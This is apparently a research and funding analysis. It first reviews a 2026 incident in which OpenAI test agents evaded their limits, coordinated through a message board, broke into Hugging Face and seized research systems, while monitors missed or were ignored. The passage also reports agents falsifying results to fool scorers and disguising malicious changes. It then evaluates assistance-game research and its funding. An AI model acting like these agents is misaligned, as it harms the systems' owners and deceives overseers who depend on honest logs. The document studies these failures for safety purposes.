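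This is strong evidence for explicit limits, though OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The result is also surprising, because agents ignored the limits in their ExploitGym instructions. One possible explanation is that those instructions warned that other methods would fail, which presented the limit as a condition for passing. The agents then treated it as a problem to solve and looked for ways to make forbidden methods appear legitimate. A prompt that states what the agent has permission to do, as a mandate does, may work differently. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same limit in both forms.

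Cutting the number of attackers a hundredfold, from 700 to seven, would be a great improvement but would still leave some risk in tests of this size. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

### What OpenAI's monitors noticed

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. Later alerts came from ordinary security monitoring:

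| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them with Hugging Face the next day |

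Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in. It failed to act on the 27 June alert. Two weeks before the break-in, a security tool had detected the activity and staff had found the message board, but nobody stopped the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication in early July.

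The attack itself triggered no alert at OpenAI while it was under way. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came more than eight days later. By then, Hugging Face had cut off their access and publicly disclosed the attack. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time agents gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems.

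AISI says it contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, after general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. But the activity had lasted from 25 to 28 July, so the first actions may have gone unnoticed for days.

### Monitoring the agents' reasoning

OpenAI previously focused on monitoring the written reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, and paid less attention to training and tests. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, leaving ample time to stop it.

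That claim is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and knowing what to look for makes any monitor look better. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. Suppose it runs 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would have 200 false alarms to investigate, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each. To have only five false alarms, OpenAI would need a monitor that wrongly flags just one agent in 4,000. Staff who face many false alarms are also more likely to dismiss a real one. On 27 June, they dismissed a real one even though they had far fewer alerts to handle.

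OpenAI tested the monitor for its long-horizon model by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. But one missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since it restored access to the model. However, it published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, and a monitor offers no protection in parts of a company where it isn't installed.

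Monitors also need accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all apparently in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different logs. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and only rarely people, but a false record could mislead anyone who relied on it.

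METR's investigation also shows how unreliable AI reviewers can be. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for METR's staff to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The reviewers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One failed to say clearly that an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one, and a second suggested that the first may have overstated the concern. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. It used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, but this included repeated analyses and is not the price of routine monitoring.

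OpenAI also plans to use more reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training, which could leave fewer incidents for monitors to catch. But Wong and colleagues found that training against a monitor can teach a model to exploit the monitor's mistakes. If OpenAI used the same signals for training and for detecting incidents, a fall in alerts could mean that agents had become safer or that the monitor was missing more incidents. OpenAI would need separate checks, kept out of training, to tell which.

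The safety cases that OpenAI called for in September could help if they addressed these weaknesses. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Before a training run continued, its safety case could state how many of the run's tasks have no known solution and what reward an agent gets for saying so. It could also report how well the monitors detect failures their designers had not seen, and how many false alarms they raise. It should name the person who must stop the run after a serious alert, because detection achieved little on 27 June when nobody had that obligation.

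### What incident reports cannot show

None of these reports shows how an agent with different training would have behaved. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how to correct it. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the causes. METR expects these investigations could take weeks or months.

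Researchers could use OpenAI's new evaluation to compare two ways of training the same model directly. They would train two copies on the same tasks. One copy would get a reward for reporting unsolvable tasks, and the other would train with a simulated person who can answer questions and refuse permission. Both would then attempt the evaluation with the same production prompt. If the copy trained with a simulated person compromised at least as much infrastructure as the other, a better outcome reward would be enough to address this kind of failure.

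Incident reports are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents in the July tests. If there were 20,000, 3.5% of them joined the attack; if there were 70,000, 1% did. Over 90% of the agents that had spent hours on the message board joined. The lower figures include agents that may never have found the board, so they are weak evidence of what those agents would have done if they had. OpenAI and AISI disabled some safeguards for their tests, and OpenAI used an experimental model, so none of the figures applies directly to a programmer's coding agent.

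Published cases leave out incidents that nobody noticed and sessions in which an agent reached a limit, stopped and asked. Ten known incidents could mean that a monitor caught ten out of eleven, or ten out of a hundred. Records of ordinary use would better show how often deployed agents stop and ask, but a simple count of questions could mislead. An agent that often asks about file names but never asks before publishing someone's work would look cautious. Researchers would also need to record what was at stake each time an agent asked or went ahead without asking.

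## Track record, funding and expert judgement

Funders have to decide before anyone has good records of how deployed agents behave, but they can examine what the older research has produced. Work on assistance games has had ten years, counting from the 2016 CIRL paper, and a fair amount of philanthropic money.

### Ten years of results

The theory has lasted best. The off-switch game gave exact conditions under which an uncertain agent should defer, and critics such as Carey and Neth used similar models to show where deference fails. The ideas also became a standard reference point. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out four common assumptions, including that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences as fully as possible, and argues that most approaches to alignment share at least two of them. Its first example is inverse reinforcement learning. But these assumptions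 come from economics and decision theory, so the agenda deserves credit only for applying them to AI.

There is less experimental evidence. For nine years researchers tested assistance games only on small problems, until Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant in 2025. They left tests on language models for future work. No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a frontier model in an assistance game, but this is only weak evidence that none has, because developers publish few details of their training.

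Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, gives a rough measure of recent activity. It lists five papers, and Russell or Anca Dragan, a co-author of the original CIRL paper, helped write four of them. Two of the five, including the empowerment study by Ellis and colleagues, present methods for helping people without inferring their rewards. By this count, the field is small, depends heavily on two senior researchers at one university, and is partly moving away from reward inference, its founding method.

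However, the list omits *CollabLLM* and the other experiments that trained language models with hidden goals, as well as recent work on learning rewards from expert solutions. Including them would more than double the count. But most of that work draws little on assistance-game theory, so it shows that researchers are taking up these problems, but not that the older agenda led them to do so.

### What reached practice

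Reward learning was the idea that spread furthest, in the form of RLHF. If researchers originally expected developers to learn goals from people instead of writing them by hand, that happened within a few years. Any expectation that assistants would remain uncertain about their users' goals has not been met. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages such uncertainty, because an assistant trying to earn a high rating for each response has little reason to ask a question or hedge.

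It is also unclear how much credit the agenda deserves for RLHF's success. In an online discussion from around 2023, Rohin Shah credited CHAI, Russell's group at Berkeley, with much of the early work on RLHF. He also called chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "very assistance-flavored" and considered this a successful prediction. But he thought it unlikely that the group's work on CIRL had done much to bring them about, which made the research look less useful in hindsight. For a funder, a correct prediction is worth little if the research didn't influence the outcome.

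The older research's influence on later work is easier to trace. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda for grant applicants, includes the problem of training a reward model when human judges see only part of an AI system's output, and refers to a 2024 paper by Lang, Russell, Dragan and others. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* recommends a 2018 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield that compares a reward function to a contract that can't cover every situation. Both papers apply ideas from the older research to current problems, and neither requires training an agent in an assistance game.

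### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, helped launch CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) records the first grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) record the next two:

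| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch the centre |
| November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | Support graduate students and postdoctoral researchers |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | Expand research and student training |

Open Philanthropy also recommended funding for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that works with CHAI: $705,000 for researchers and other support, $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and $500,000 for interns. The six grants total about $20 million, not counting grants to the charity in 2017 and 2019.

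That figure is not the cost of ten years of assistance-game research. In explaining the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy emphasised building a field, saying that a centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and take it up as a career. Inverse reinforcement learning appeared in one of four suggested research topics. Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. The centre could have met both conditions even if assistance-game research had produced nothing useful.

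The grants were also well below the roughly $7 million a year that Russell expected the centre could eventually spend with full funding. The first averaged $1.1 million a year and the renewal $2.4 million, although the centre had other funders. If the renewal ran for five years from its award date, it ended in early 2026, so whether to provide new funding is a current question.

Some of this money led to the agenda's largest experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI and its fellowship for Laidlaw, who also had a US defence fellowship. The US National Science Foundation supported Dragan and one of the students. The experiment took place nine years after the first grant and had several funders, so it can't show what any one grant achieved. But it does suggest that paying for students and a stable research group can produce results that a two-year project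 would miss.

### What funders ask for now

Recent calls for proposals include many of the problems that motivated assistance games but seldom use the name. The largest example is the Alignment Project, an international fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications and awarded £27 million to 60 of them, or about £450,000 per project.

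The institute's agenda for that round covers how to train and test reward models, and how to model alignment as a game between a person and an AI agent. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* covers how to train systems on judgements from people with biases, limited attention and gaps in their knowledge, which is close to the old problem of a wrong user model. None of these three parts mentions assistance games, but one project the institute highlighted comes fairly close. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are using economic theory to study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time.

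*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, is more direct. Its research questions include how models can "represent value uncertainty appropriately" and act well when it is unclear which values should apply. Another question is about methods that preserve human agency, and one possible measure is the improvement that a person and an AI system achieve together. A well-designed assistance-game experiment could address both questions. Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $5 million over one to three years, but the deadline passed in May 2026.

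Smaller funders support related work under other headings. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $233,264 to a Harvard project that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer several people's preferences and then combines them into one policy. The project is about fairness between people, whereas most assistance-game research assumes a single user.

Researchers can therefore already seek funding for much of this work by describing it as research on reward models, human error or value uncertainty. A dedicated programme would add most where those descriptions don't fit, such as training a tool-using agent with a hidden goal and a simulated user. However, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

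### What researchers think of it

Most expert opinion on the agenda is scattered across online comments. Around 2022, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo said that pessimism about Russell's approach was widespread. He agreed with the complaint that Russell had rejected in an exchange with Yudkowsky, and called the agent's uncertainty a distraction. Others in the discussion were less dismissive. One liked CIRL but called it a first step with many unsolved problems.

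Around 2023, a critic made the stronger claim that people now widely saw assistance games as "mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", citing Shah and another alignment researcher, Alex Turner. A reader followed the links and found that neither supported the claim. The first led to Shah's reviews of Russell's book and related papers. The second led to a general page of Turner's comments, including one that criticised CIRL but didn't call it irrelevant.

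Shah said it was inaccurate to say he thought the work was mostly irrelevant, but fair to call him "mildly against" more of it. He noted that he and others had already used deep learning to solve assistance games, though he thought other alignment problems were more pressing. Turner, asked privately, said he did think the work was mostly irrelevant, "with moderate confidence". The reader who had checked the links disagreed with Turner. The claim of a wide consensus therefore rested on two named experts, only one of whom held the view attributed to him.

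The agenda's supporters are not neutral either. Russell and Dragan have spent years on the idea. They co-wrote *AssistanceZero* (2025), which says that assistance games "can be a superior framework" for training helpful assistants and repeats Russell's 2019 argument that they could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. The experiment behind the first claim compared their assistant with imitation, not with a full version of RLHF.

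This evidence is highly selective, because people who comment on research forums are not a random sample of experts, and those who lose interest or change their minds seldom announce it. Most of the sceptical remarks also date from before late 2024, when developers began to rely heavily on outcome training. Shah and Turner were judging the agenda's relevance to chatbots that answered one message at a time, not to agents that work for hours without a user present. Their reasons may still apply, but a funder should ask Shah and Turner for their current views.

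A small survey would be inexpensive and more informative. It could describe each of the four kinds of revival, which range from diagnosing failures with the theory to training agents with hidden goals, and ask researchers how they would divide $10 million between these and other safety work. Respondents should include engineers who train agents, since they know which problems remain after environment hardening, and the survey should record whether each respondent has worked on assistance games.

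### The argument from neglect

The best financial argument for a revival is that a philanthropist's money may make more difference where few others are spending. Developers will pay for verifiers, hardened environments and monitors anyway, because they need them to sell reliable products. The argument holds even if assistance games are no more promising than verifiers. Grant-makers often assess a proposal by its importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra money would bring), and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes write-ups of this kind as part of the foundation's work.

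To take invented figures, suppose developers spend $500 million a year on hardening and monitoring, and everyone together spends $5 million a year on assistance games. Suppose also that within each line of research, every doubling of spending does the same amount of good. A grant of $5 million would double the spending on assistance games but increase the spending on hardening and monitoring by only 1%, which is about a seventieth of a doubling. The grant should go to hardening and monitoring only if a doubling there would do more than about 70 times as much good as a doubling for assistance games.

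That result depends on the chance that the neglected research works at all. If there is a 10% chance that assistance games will ever improve trained agents, the threshold falls from 70 to about 7. At 1% it falls below 1, and the grant should go to hardening even if doubling that work does no more good than doubling assistance-game research would if it succeeded. Neglect can also be a sign of low promise. Shah and others left the area after working on it or studying it closely, and a funder should count that against the agenda unless something important has changed since.

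The calculation also treats all hardening work as equally well funded. Developers have strong reasons to repair their own training tasks but weaker reasons to publish what they find or pay outsiders to check it. UK AISI expects hardening to leave the harder-to-catch hacks in place, and wants researchers to model whether repeated repairs lead to increasingly complex hacks. Evidence that they do would be valuable to the public and embarrassing to a developer, so philanthropic money could matter as much for this kind of research as for assistance games.

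Developers do fund some research with no immediate product. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. Developers also have commercial reasons to fund some of the revival, because users prefer an assistant that asks good questions. They have less reason to fund experiments on whether an agent accepts a refusal that makes it less productive, or trials that compare their products with a simpler alternative.

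Human judgement may be the most neglected subject. AISI describes the judgements that alignment training relies on as "strikingly under-examined", and calls for research on problems such as bias, limited attention and conflicting values. Better data on how people express goals and notice mistakes would improve user models, reward models and monitoring. A funder unsure whether assistance games will work could start by funding this research, and would lose little if assistance games fail.

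### Slow results and short timelines

The agenda's slow pace is a serious objection to reviving it. It took nine years to get from the CIRL paper to the Minecraft assistant. If developers settle on their main training methods within a few years, research that arrives later may have no effect. Suppose a result loses a quarter of its remaining influence for every year it takes. A one-year project then keeps 75% of its influence and a nine-year project about 7.5%, so the slower project would have to produce a result ten times as important to be worth as much.

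Future work may go faster than the track record suggests, however. For most of those years, researchers had no language models that could play a user, propose possible goals or act as the assistant. The work sped up once such models were available, and several groups published hidden-goal experiments with them in 2025 and 2026. Comparing two versions of a small tool-using agent could probably produce a result within a year, while training a new generation of specialists, as the 2016 grant set out to do, would take much longer. Short timelines therefore favour specific experiments over another large centre.

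Joar Skalse's programme has the clearest schedule. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he estimated that with more researchers, a theory of outer alignment would take one to three years, which would put it between early 2026 and early 2028. The estimate may be optimistic because he was recruiting for the programme. He based it on his fast progress, but several of his results showed that inference from behaviour is fragile. A complete theory might therefore arrive on time but consist largely of warnings, which would help developers avoid unreliable methods without giving them a reliable one.

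### What automated research does to costs

Skalse's estimate left out the possibility that AI systems would become good at proving theorems. If they do, theory will take less effort, but so will competing work. AI agents already attack and repair verifiers in the automated procedure that Zeng and colleagues tested. The effort required should fall fastest where a program can check the result, and slowest where researchers need new data from people.

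The following invented budgets show how this could change a funder's choices:

| Project | Work that AI could do | Work that needs people | Total now | Total if AI makes its part ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harden 1,000 training tasks | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $190,000 |
| Prove when a type of agent defers | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $65,000 |
| Compare two assistants with real users | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $320,000 |

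Every project becomes cheaper, but by different amounts. The user study costs half as much as the hardening project at the start and about 1.7 times as much at the end. A funder who looked only at cost per project would move money away from user studies, even though they would then be the part of the research hardest to automate.

Making theorems easier to prove would help assistance-game and value-learning research less than one might expect, because a proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a user model but not that the model describes real users. Wrong user models led to some of the most damaging results in the theory. An automated researcher rewarded for proving theorems could produce many correct ones that rest on false assumptions about users. Someone would still have to choose assumptions worth testing and then test them.

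People would also have to check the automated work. UK AISI warns that future systems able to do alignment research may also be able to cause serious harm, and that human auditors may not know the code they review. If nearly everything they see is fine, they will also struggle to stay alert for rare failures. These burdens apply to automated hardening as much as to automated theory, and the savings in the table don't account for them.

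Waiting also has some value. If proofs will cost a third as much in two years, a funder could support three times as many purely mathematical projects by waiting, provided the results would still arrive in time to matter. User studies gain much less from a delay, and their data would be useful to the people or AI systems that do the later research.
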